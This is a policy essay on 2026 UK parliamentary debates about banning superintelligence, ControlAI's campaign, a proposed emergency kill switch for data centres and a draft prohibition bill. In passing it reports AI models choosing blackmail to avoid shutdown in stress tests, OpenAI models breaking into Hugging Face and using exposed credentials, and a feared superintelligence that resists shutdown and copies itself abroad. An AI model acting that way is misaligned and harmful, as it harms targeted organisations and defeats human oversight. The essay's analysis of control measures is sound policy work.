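Strasburger set out the argument from expert opinion most fully. He cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which, he said, a majority saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He argued that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry.

The comparison with aviation is inexact, because engineers can use many thousands of flights to estimate how often an aircraft will fail, while a researcher's 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened. But being unable to measure a risk is a poor reason to take it, and a regulator would not let an airline fly a new aircraft if nobody had worked out how safe it was.

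A more serious difficulty is that experts disagree. Tarassenko pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton thinks superintelligence is near, while Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, thinks it is a long way off and that language models will not lead to it. The Library reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI would actively escape control, but agreed that existing systems could not. Seven months after the Library published its briefing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the agreement about existing systems is less reassuring than it was in January.

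Disagreement about timing is a weaker objection than it appears, because a ban on something nobody can yet build does very little harm. For years, Warnock's limit did not restrict researchers, since they could not have kept an embryo alive for 14 days anyway. A moratorium would do more harm only if it also stopped useful work. Patel worried that it might, citing protein research. But AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is a specialised system, and supporters of a ban say they want to leave such systems alone.

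The warnings alone do not justify a moratorium, however, and some of the people whom members quoted wanted something else. Cass read out a statement by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was asking for policies to make companies' practices transparent. Fairfax said that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. But the chief executive was still developing more powerful models. He may be acting inconsistently, or he may think it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. A legislator who defers to him on the risk needs a reason not to defer to him on the remedy. One possible reason is that he has money at stake in the remedy and much less to gain from exaggerating the risk.

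Some of the evidence was also weaker than it sounded in the chamber. Goldsmith, Markham and the bishop all mentioned AI that had resorted to blackmail when it faced shutdown, and the bishop called these early examples of "super AI". They were ordinary models, and the Library's briefing makes clear that researchers were stress-testing them in an imaginary company. The result shows that a model can choose a harmful method nobody asked for, but not what a superintelligence would do.

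Expert opinion therefore makes a strong case for giving the state power to test models and for preparing a limit in advance. It makes a good case for a moratorium only if other countries would keep to it.

### Could anyone check?

Markham gave the clearest argument that some countries would not keep to a moratorium. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, massive infrastructure and the resources of a state, and other countries can see the work going on, yet North Korea still built one. He thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a moratorium would restrain only those who honoured it. He also thought whoever built superintelligence first would probably take everything.

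Goldsmith had suggested part of an answer three weeks earlier, though he did not speak in the second debate. The most advanced AI depends on chips that manufacturers can make only with scarce, specialised lithography machines, and companies install these chips in enormous data centres. Inspectors could in principle keep track of the machines, the chips and the buildings. Al-Qaeda was a poor example for Markham to choose here, because a terrorist group would find it very hard to assemble the hardware of a leading AI company, though it might steal a finished model.

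But counting chips would not be enough. The same data centre can train a medical model or a much more dangerous one, so inspectors would have to know what was running inside it, and companies and armies would resist showing them. Better methods might also reduce the hardware a developer needs, which would make an agreement that worked at first slowly harder to police. Foster asked for "verifiable commitments" from every country that develops AI, but nobody on 29 January explained how inspectors would verify them. Strasburger admitted that a moratorium would be even harder to enforce than to agree, and said there was no choice, which is a reason to try but doesn't show that a moratorium would work.

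The treaties that members cited offer only limited encouragement. Hunt's nuclear example was presumably the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. It involved only two countries and weapons that inspectors could count, and it collapsed in 2019. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because, as Hunt said, 98% of the world's nations have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took until 2009 to be ratified by every country, although Clement-Jones claimed that all had signed it within two years of 1987. It had started to work long before 2009, and manufacturers also developed substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Specialised AI might be a similar substitute, but only if it gave companies and governments most of what they hope to get from superintelligence.

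Markham ended by attacking a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had proposed an international one. Hunt's case depends on each government believing that it would lose control of a superintelligence even if it built the first one. Markham assumed that the winner of the race would be able to use the superintelligence it built. Governments that agree with Markham will cheat on a moratorium if they can. Verification would matter less if Hunt's view became common among the states that could build such a system, because they would have much less reason to cheat.

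Demis Hassabis's position is a smaller example of the problem. At Davos in January he said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. Hunt told the Lords that "we should take him at his word". By February he was writing that there were no signs that companies could or would stop by themselves. Both statements can be true, because a promise to stop once everybody else does requires no action until somebody organises the agreement.

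### Would a British lead matter?

Leong told peers that American companies were the main providers of today's most advanced AI, and that the government aimed for resilience and strategic advantage, not complete self-reliance. A ban in Britain would directly affect Google DeepMind, but its American owner could move the work elsewhere.

The case for leading therefore depends on Britain persuading other countries. Britain had some success at Bletchley, though the declaration was not binding. Other countries have since set up institutes modelled on AISI. But Clement-Jones pointed out that Britain did not sign the text agreed at the Paris summit in February 2025. At oral questions on 26 January, Camrose suggested that political uncertainty might reduce Britain's ability to bring countries together. If Neville-Jones was right about Trump, even skilful British diplomacy would have failed in early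 2026.

Harding's example avoids some of these problems, because Warnock did not wait for a treaty. Her committee settled what was acceptable in Britain, and Hunt thought the framework had given British researchers a competitive advantage. Tarassenko, who rejected a moratorium, supported a commission like Warnock's, so it was one of the few proposals that appealed to both sides. Clement-Jones told peers that a Lords committee had recommended the same approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it. When Harding proposed such a commission on 26 January, Lloyd said that AISI was already working with other institutes on AI's effects on society and that this was "bearing great fruit".

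A Warnock committee for AI would find it harder to set a limit than the original did, because the original's 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to measure. Tarassenko recommended a five-level scale of ability from Google DeepMind, on which general-purpose AI was still at the first level and the fifth, superintelligence, would be a system that outperforms every human being. This definition is helpful, but a regulator who relied on it would find out that a company had crossed the line only after it had built the system. A workable limit would have to apply to something inspectors can observe earlier, such as the amount of computing power or the ability to carry out AI research unaided.

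### ControlAI's part in the debates

Four speakers acknowledged ControlAI's help. Fairfax thanked it for supporting him "in preparing this speech". In the same debate Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited briefings by its advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Hunt and Foster thanked it on 29 January, when Clement-Jones also summarised its proposals. lgonza and a co-author say in their assessment of the campaign that ControlAI "spearheaded" the two debates.

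The speeches contain other signs of a common source. In December Goldsmith said that Britain should "resume its global leadership" on AI security by championing an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and in January Fairfax asked Britain to "resume its leadership" on AI safety and champion such an agreement. Goldsmith warned on 8 January against "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and three weeks later Foster warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes". Ritchie and Sobel quoted the same sentence from an OpenAI blog post. This is not improper, since campaigners brief members on every subject and civil servants write most of what ministers say. But several speakers who gave the same reasons did not reach them independently, so a count of speeches exaggerates how many people had thought the matter through for themselves.

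Their interest predated ControlAI's briefings, though. Fairfax said that he had first spoken about the subject as a hereditary peer in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) shows that in April 2023, more than a year before the briefings began, he was on a Lords committee examining AI in weapons with Browne and Clement-Jones. Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. ControlAI seems to have given members who were already concerned precise demands and the material to argue for them. Fairfax and Hunt then each used their only question for short debate of the year on the subject.

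Their motives are harder to establish than their reasons. Colgrain, a Conservative, pointed to an unkept promise, which can embarrass a Labour government. Party advantage cannot explain Hunt's position, because he was criticising his own side and had been one of its ministers. Clement-Jones has declared that he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation, and Kidron has fought technology companies over children's safety and copyright for years. Berger told Ahmed in July that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", so she was worried about national decline, an older kind of concern, as well as superintelligence.

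## The proposed power to shut down AI systems and data centres

After the short debates of early 2026, which could not change the law, Alex Sobel tabled an amendment that spring to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of British data centres, or of the AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Campaigners and the press call this power a kill switch. The Commons debated the amendment in June without voting on it. In September the government rejected a similar proposal in the Lords, and in October it tabled a different AI amendment of its own.

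### Why campaigners chose a cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates 2018 regulations that require organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health to protect their computer systems. It has little to do with superintelligence. The UK Government's *Summary of the Bill* says the Bill's purpose is to ensure that people can switch on the lights, get safe water from the tap and rely on the NHS.

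The bill suited campaigners because it brings data centres under these rules for the first time. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a data centre counts if its computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own needs. Ofcom would regulate them, and the rules would also bind foreign operators that deliver the service in the UK. Companies that break the rules could face fines of up to £17 million or 4% of annual turnover, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Part 3 of the bill also gives ministers new powers, including one to make further regulations, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Sobel could therefore use the bill's definition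 of a data centre and its regulation-making power instead of designing a new system of regulation.

The timing also helped. Bills left unfinished at the end of a parliamentary session normally lapse, but when the session ended in April the government carried this one over into the next, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that it returned to the Commons on 14 May at report stage, when any MP can propose changes. But the bill was about the security of computer networks, which limited the emergencies that Sobel's power could cover.

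### What would count as an emergency

Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a new clause with twelve subsections. The first provides only that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State the power to shut down AI systems and data centres. If the clause passed, a minister would still have to make the regulations before the power existed, and one who disliked the idea could choose not to.

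Once the regulations existed, the Secretary of State could order a shutdown with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant computer networks.
- An AI system has caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously.
- The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the UK's national security, defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

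The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services. The clause defines an AI system broadly enough to include a spam filter, so the power is narrow only because of these tests.

In a debate on national emergencies on 2 June, Sobel told MPs that the power would cover the threats of AI-driven cyberattacks and of superintelligent AI being developed in UK data centres. He said ministers could use it when things had gone wrong or there was enough evidence that they would, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Andrea Miotti made the same claim about superintelligence "being developed on UK soil" in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

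The text covers the first threat much better than the second. A company still training a superintelligence would not have made it available to the public, and the system might not have compromised any network. Read literally, the clause would give a minister who found out about the project no power to stop it until the system was in use and something had already gone wrong. A model that broke out of a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's did in July, would raise the same difficulty if the company had not yet released it. A lawyer might argue that the bill makes data centres an essential service, so a model running in one is available to its operator. But that is a strained argument to rely on in an emergency, and the clause would still require a compromise to have already happened.

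Superintelligence appears only near the end of the clause, in a list of subjects for a report that the government would have had to give Parliament every six months. The list includes AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and mentions that people describe some of these as superintelligent. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this wording as a definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in any law. This wording would only have required ministers to report on such systems, not allowed them to shut one down.

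### From the order to the restart

The Secretary of State would decide alone, without a judge's prior approval. Within seven days, they would have to give Parliament a report with the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel's clause has no national security exception to these duties, which makes it stricter than the government's proposal for the bill's own national security directions to regulated organisations. A minister first assured MPs that Parliament would be able to scrutinise those directions in some form. According to an MP's complaint in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), he then wrote on 19 February that the government would give Parliament copies by default, except where national security prevented it.

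Much of the clause is about preparing for a shutdown order. Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State, and hold regular exercises. This may be the most useful part of the proposal. A minister can already telephone a data centre, but the staff may have no quick way to find every machine running a particular model, or to check that the caller is the minister.

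Breaking these rules would be an offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator had broken them or was about to, officials could close the premises, turn off the systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk. The clause does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order, although the regulations could.

The amendment only requires officials to give the operator written notice after they have acted, as soon as reasonably practicable, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown. Giving notice afterwards makes sense in an emergency, when a warning might delay action too long. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. However, the notice requirement and this route to the High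 Court apply only when officials use the enforcement powers, not when they issue the original order. An operator that obeyed at once would apparently have to use ordinary judicial review, and could be worse placed to claim compensation than one that had to be forced to comply. The government could easily have corrected this if it had wanted the power.

Before reopening, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause sets no time limit on a shutdown and leaves who decides when the measures are good enough to be set out in the regulations. A company could lose a great deal of money while waiting for that decision.

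### The backers and the Commons debate

Eleven MPs had added their names to Sobel's by early June. Seven were Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Freeman, a former science and technology minister, was probably the most useful, because nobody could easily call him hostile to the industry. Including Sobel, that made 12 MPs, compared with the 44 on ControlAI's list.

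ControlAI says it was "happy to work with" Sobel on the amendment, and Miotti promoted it publicly. Both men argued for it on grounds of sovereignty as well as safety. Sobel told MPs that Britain was not truly sovereign while it was "helpless to act in an AI emergency", and that most people would be surprised to learn there was no "big red button" for a dangerous data centre. The sovereignty argument was shrewd, because many MPs who have never thought about extinction worry that Britain depends too much on foreign technology. The rest of his speech was about flooding, soil and ecosystem collapse, so he presented superintelligence alongside more familiar emergencies.

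When the bill returned to the Commons on 16 June, MPs debated the clause together with nearly twenty other proposed new clauses, on subjects including supermarkets, electoral registers and Chinese-made components. Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

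MPs voted on only three proposals that day, and the government won each time, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. They rejected a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77, a register of threatening foreign powers by 258 to 151, and a limit on sharing information with countries that do not hold fair trials by 246 to 162. They did not vote on the shutdown power or on amendment 6, which would have given AISI technical information about cyber incidents involving machine learning within 72 hours. The amendment was close to what PauseAI UK had wanted from the bill. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

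Sobel would almost certainly have lost a vote, and a heavy defeat might have damaged the campaign. But without a vote, nobody can know how many of the MPs on ControlAI's list would have defied their whips to support a real legal power.

### Clement-Jones and Tarassenko in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in early September, when the bill was in Grand Committee, where peers examine legislation line by line. By then, several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems, which made the idea easier to explain. He argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that he called the power a "vital safety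 net" for stopping a runaway system before it could reach critical infrastructure. Like Sobel, he wanted the power to extend to data centres.

Clement-Jones wanted limits on ministers' powers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that he tried to delete another part of the same bill, which would let the Secretary of State change the rules on consulting on and scrutinising a code of practice. He seems to have seen emergencies as a special case.

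In January, Lord Tarassenko asked ministers to consult on giving AISI a legal basis. He later tabled three amendments on legal powers for the institute. Mondaq attributes the amendments partly to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. It also mentions an open letter in which 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI-run cyberattacks would spread within months.

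The two peers' proposals would work better together. A minister would need reasonable grounds to order a shutdown, and the company that built a model would usually have the best evidence about it. If AISI had a legal right to examine models, ministers might learn of a danger before it affected a hospital or power station. A kill switch might never be used, but testing powers would be useful even in years without an emergency.

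Some peers wanted to rebuild the system more thoroughly. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules as threats appeared. Lord Holmes, who had earlier tried to create a single AI regulator through a private member's bill, supported him, but the government rejected the proposal.

Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so neither Clement-Jones nor Tarassenko could have forced a decision there. Peers mostly use this stage to find out what ministers think before deciding whether to press for a vote later.

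### The government's refusal

A government spokesperson responded on 11 September that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, that AISI would continue to study the risks, and that the bill already improved the security of data centres. Officials said the government was considering whether it needed further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

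The first sentence is true but does not answer the proposal, because neither Sobel nor Clement-Jones had suggested turning off AI in general. The power Sobel proposed would apply to a particular system or building after it had contributed to a serious compromise. Relying on companies' responsibility is also odd, because the amendment is meant for cases in which a company has already failed. The point about other countries is stronger.

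### One model in London and Virginia

Suppose an American company runs copies of an AI agent in two data centres, one near London and one in Virginia. British hospitals use the agent to manage appointments and records. Copies at both sites then start exploiting a flaw in the hospitals' networks, and doctors across the country lose access to patients' records.

This would meet Sobel's tests because the hospitals' networks are compromised, the AI system is the cause, providers of an essential service use it, and the disruption is large. The Secretary of State could order the London operator to shut down the agent alone, which would leave the building's other customers unaffected. If the operator could not tell which machines the agent was using, the minister could shut down the whole building.

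Either order would stop the London copies, provided the operator had installed the equipment and practised using it. Being foreign would not exempt the American owner, because the bill covers foreign operators that provide services in the UK. This matters because Amazon and Microsoft alone have an estimated 70–80% of the public cloud market, as Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, told MPs in June.

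British officials cannot close a data centre in Virginia, so the copies there would keep running and could still reach the hospitals over the internet. Cloud systems are often designed to send work to another site when one fails, so the tasks from London might restart in America within minutes. The minister would have to ask the company or the American government for help. Meanwhile, the hospitals would have to disconnect their systems or repair the flaw.

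The order's effect would depend on how the agents had divided the work. If the London copies were directing the attack, or held stolen passwords that the others needed, the attack might stop altogether. If every copy worked alone, the order might only slow the attack. It could still be useful, because hospital staff would have more time to respond and investigators could examine the machines in London.

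If the company were using the two sites to train a more powerful, unreleased model, losing the British machines would probably stop the training until the company found replacements. A shutdown would therefore be quite effective for a while, but Sobel's wording would probably not allow one in this case.

The government was right that a British order could not contain a model that was also running abroad. But most of the bill has the same weakness. Making a British hospital improve its security does nothing to stop attackers in other countries, yet ministers still think it worth doing. Kelly reported a related objection, that a kill switch solves only half the problem while British firms depend on foreign technology. For this power, where the machines are matters more than who owns them. Locating more of the computing that Britain uses in Britain would make a shutdown power more effective,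 but also more disruptive to use.

### Could a kill switch do harm?

Using the power could cause the large-scale disruption it was supposed to prevent, which is a better objection than any the government gave. On 16 June, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity". Shutting one down could stop payments, hospital systems and emergency communications that had nothing to do with the AI. Sobel's clause reduces this danger by letting ministers target a single AI system. A better draft would also require them to conclude that a shutdown would do less harm than leaving the system on.

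The shutdown equipment could also be sabotaged. In the same debate, MPs from both main parties warned about kill switches hidden in Chinese-made equipment. The Labour chair of Parliament's national security committee said Norway and Denmark had found them in hundreds of imported buses. Equipment that could turn off every large AI data centre in Britain would be a very attractive target for a hostile state. The clause provides for secure communication channels, which is the right precaution but doesn't guarantee security. Requiring someone at each site to confirm the order and carry it out would be safer, though slower.

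Ministers may also have more power than Sobel suggested. The bill's national security directions might be broad enough to cover a shutdown, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations. But neither power would provide equipment or staff who had rehearsed a shutdown, and lawyers might have to spend the first hours of an emergency working out whether an order was legal.

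The hardest problem comes from the campaigners' own argument that a superintelligence would resist shutdown and copy itself. If they are right, it would probably have left the British data centre before a minister signed the order. A kill switch is most likely to work on systems that are dangerous but still fairly easy to contain, like the agents of 2026. That is reason enough to have one, but it should not reassure anyone who accepts the extinction argument. Sobel himself called the powers only "an essential first step".

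### The government's October amendment

A month after the refusal, the government's emphasis had changed. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents of this kind. He also said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services and could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. These arguments could also support Clement-Jones and Tarassenko's amendments.

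The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. It would help ministers find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations would set out the details later, after consultation with industry. In a comment piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described what is presumably the same clause more dramatically. She wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

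Both descriptions could be accurate, since investigating an incident properly might require access to a model that a foreign company owns. If Smith is right about the clause's scope, it is closer to Tarassenko's proposal than to Sobel's, because it is about examining AI systems, not switching them off. The clause might be more useful than a kill switch against models developed abroad, at least where the company wants to keep its business in Britain. But companies cannot know what they will have to do until ministers write the regulations, and a later government could write weak ones.

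On the same occasion, the government announced that it would limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. In June it had mustered 246 votes to defeat Sir Iain Duncan Smith's amendment on sharing information with countries such as China. The new restriction seems to address much of his concern, so MPs who lost a vote on the bill could still get some of what they wanted.

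The bill had reached report stage in the Lords by late September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, and the government was still amending it in the second half of October. It is unclear whether peers voted on a shutdown power at report stage, or whether the bill had finished its passage by December. The Commons would have to agree to any changes the Lords made, so MPs who never got to vote on Sobel's clause could still have a say on the government's clause.

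## The bill to prohibit superintelligence and the letter to the Prime Minister

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel used a Ten Minute Rule slot to introduce a bill that would make it a crime to build superintelligence in the UK. The bill went much further than the shutdown power, which he had called only a first step. The government refused to support the bill the same day. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back it, without success.

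Hardly anyone expected the bill to become law, but it specified what a ban would forbid, which ControlAI's statement and the speeches in the Lords left open. It would restrict a good deal of AI that nobody would call superintelligent.

### A title in the Commons and a text on a website

Sobel needed only a title to introduce the bill. ControlAI wrote the full text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) records that ControlAI released the text on 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech.

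It is unclear whether Parliament printed its own text of the bill, and published accounts differ on the bill's name. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while lawyers use ControlAI's longer title, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Two legal commentaries, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), quote the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where one copy of ControlAI's draft has "capabilities". This trivial difference suggests that ControlAI kept revising the text, so other details may have changed too.

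### What would count as superintelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with people. Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American ban bill that partly relies on this comparison, since it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

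Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the UK because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system meets the definition if it is capable of this, even if it has never done it.

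Under this approach, a court would ask whether the state could still carry out its functions. This is an advantage because the court would not have to measure intelligence or decide whether a machine had outperformed the best human mathematician.

But the definition does not require a system to be cleverer than anyone, or to act on its own. Clause 3 leaves out the word "autonomously", which ControlAI had emphasised in the shutdown amendment, so a specialised hacking program that a hostile state used against the British army might qualify. A security minister would want to stop such a program, but most people would not call it superintelligence.

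### The definition applied to two systems

One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would plainly count as an AI system under the draft bill, which covers anything that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. It can also get past other people's controls. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used exposed login details on other services, according to Mondaq.

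However, Hugging Face is a company, not one of the authorities in clause 3. A prosecutor would have to show that the model could act against the police or the Ministry of Defence in a similar way, and that serious damage to national security would follow. The first is plausible, since a government department's computers may be no harder to enter than a technology company's. The second is hard to judge because the draft does not define serious damage.

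The verbs in the definition also differ greatly in strength. A fraudster who is never caught has circumvented the police, but very little has ever neutralised an army. The model might already be illegal if circumventing one police force is enough, but it falls well short if the court reads the list as a whole and expects something close to the defeat of the state. The stricter reading seems more natural in a law about superintelligence, but a developer who might go to prison for life would want a clearer draft.

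Suppose a company in Cambridge trains a system that outperforms every human scientist. The system runs on machines with no outside connection and has followed its instructions in every test. It is superintelligent by the usual definition.

Whether clause 3 covers the system depends on the word "can". While the system stays on isolated machines, it cannot do anything to the armed forces. If someone connected it to the internet, it might be able to disable military communications, forge orders from ministers and copy itself abroad. The drafters probably meant to include what it could do once connected, since they want a court deciding whether a developer was reckless to disregard precautions that only manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. But that instruction is in a different clause, and the company's lawyers would point out that the system had never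 disobeyed anybody. To prove them wrong, an inspector might have to connect the system, which the ban is supposed to prevent.

If the system escaped and took control of a military network, it would fully meet the definition, but by then a prosecution would be of little use.

### Precursors

This is presumably why so much of the draft deals with the things that come before superintelligence. ControlAI calls them precursors and divides them into resources, skills and accelerants.

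The main resource is computing power. The Home Secretary would designate important suppliers, such as the owners of large data centres. They would have to record who uses their machines, how much each customer uses and, if they know it, for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of an offence would have to report the suspicion, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft sets no limit on how much computing power a developer may use. By contrast, the American bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

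The skills are four things that an AI system might learn to do with little or no human direction:

- break into computer systems;
- manipulate people into doing serious harm;
- obtain enough money to buy services or equipment;
- develop dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills. For example, they would filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for behaviour that makes it better at hacking. Before making the detailed rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why each precaution should work and why none goes further than necessary. The explanation would have to be reviewed at least every six months.

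The draft lists only one accelerant, automated AI research, and would ban it outright. This is research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building other AI systems, without people approving the aims and methods before each stage. The ban might affect companies sooner than any other provision in the draft. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham warned at the end of November that AI development might be approaching a point where it involved little or no human input.

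This ban has a large gap. For the four skills, the drafters made clear that nominal human involvement does not count, but they did not repeat this for automated research. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an engineer click "approve" at every stage without checking the work.

### How much AI the draft would restrict

Under clause 7, deliberately making a material improvement in one of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence and carries the same maximum penalty. Good intentions are no defence, so on a literal reading, engineers at a security firm could face life imprisonment for training an AI system to find holes in clients' networks before criminals do, as could engineers at an investment firm for training one to trade without supervision.

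A court could avoid this result because a skill is a precursor only if getting better at it reasonably suggests that superintelligence is closer. A slightly more profitable trading program probably doesn't suggest that. The Home Secretary could also describe each skill narrowly in regulations. Exempting the security firm would be harder, because hacking is the skill that worried people after July.

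AISI might have a similar problem, because the ban would bind the government as well as companies and makes no exception for safety research. Testers who trained a model further to find out how dangerous it could become might be improving a precursor skill themselves.

General-purpose models tend to get better at many things at once, and a model that writes better software will often be better at breaking into it. The draft would require developers to manage even harmless abilities that could transfer to the forbidden ones. If a new model showed a material improvement in one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had behaved unreasonably, though breaking the Home Secretary's rules would normally be enough to prove this.

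A developer that followed the rules would be fairly safe, so the future of frontier AI in Britain would depend on regulations that nobody has written. Lenient regulations would leave most work unaffected, but a strict Home Secretary could use the same powers to impose something close to the pause that PauseAI UK wants, though only within Britain. Sobel wrote in LabourList in December 2025 that a law aimed at the most powerful systems could let "specialised and tool-like" AI thrive. However, the draft sets no minimum size or level of general ability that would limit it to the most powerful systems.

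### Penalties and the Home Secretary

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or automating AI research | Life imprisonment for a person; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Breaking the rules on dangerous skills | A fine, with the limit left to regulations |
| Hiding information, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an official notice | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
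| Failing to keep or supply records about computing power | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |

On a conviction for superintelligence, the court would also have to order the destruction of the models, data, code and hardware involved, unless investigators needed them. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence would be guilty as well. To avoid guilt, an employee would have to prove that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected something and stayed in the job could hardly prove all three. Such people could instead report the offence, as the draft requires protection for whistleblowers and lighter treatment for those who report early.

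The Home Secretary would enforce all this, although Sobel had suggested AISI as the regulator in his LabourList article. The Home Secretary could still delegate enforcement to another public body, such as AISI. But there is a case for keeping AISI out of enforcement, because companies currently show it their models voluntarily and might become much more guarded if its testers could start a prosecution.

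Inspectors could demand access to any AI system and test it without letting the company watch, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence and, in an emergency, order a developer to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. The emergency power would apply to models still in development, which the shutdown amendment probably did not cover.

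### What Britain would have to do abroad

The Home Secretary would have to seek an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence and restricts its precursors. The draft sets no deadline for reaching one, since no law can make other countries agree, but Britain would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. Ministers would report to Parliament annually on the negotiations. The first report would have to set out the government's aims.

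The only governments the draft requires Britain to engage with are those of the Five Eyes alliance. The Home Secretary could choose to include China, but the draft does not require it, even though no agreement on advanced AI would be worth much without China. Giving the job to the Home Office is also strange, because the Foreign Office normally negotiates treaties.

ControlAI also planned for the possibility that the ban would fail. Ministers would have to plan how the armed forces, police and intelligence services would respond if anyone built a superintelligence, at home or abroad, and rehearse the plan every six months. A government could adopt this part without banning anything. The plan might not work, since a superintelligence could by definition neutralise the army, but rehearsals might at least show which services would fail first.

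### Sobel's reasons

Sobel opened his speech to the Commons with the problem of control, telling MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He described such a system as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said it would be able to seize control of infrastructure and run influence operations. He praised AI in general as the crucial technology of the century.

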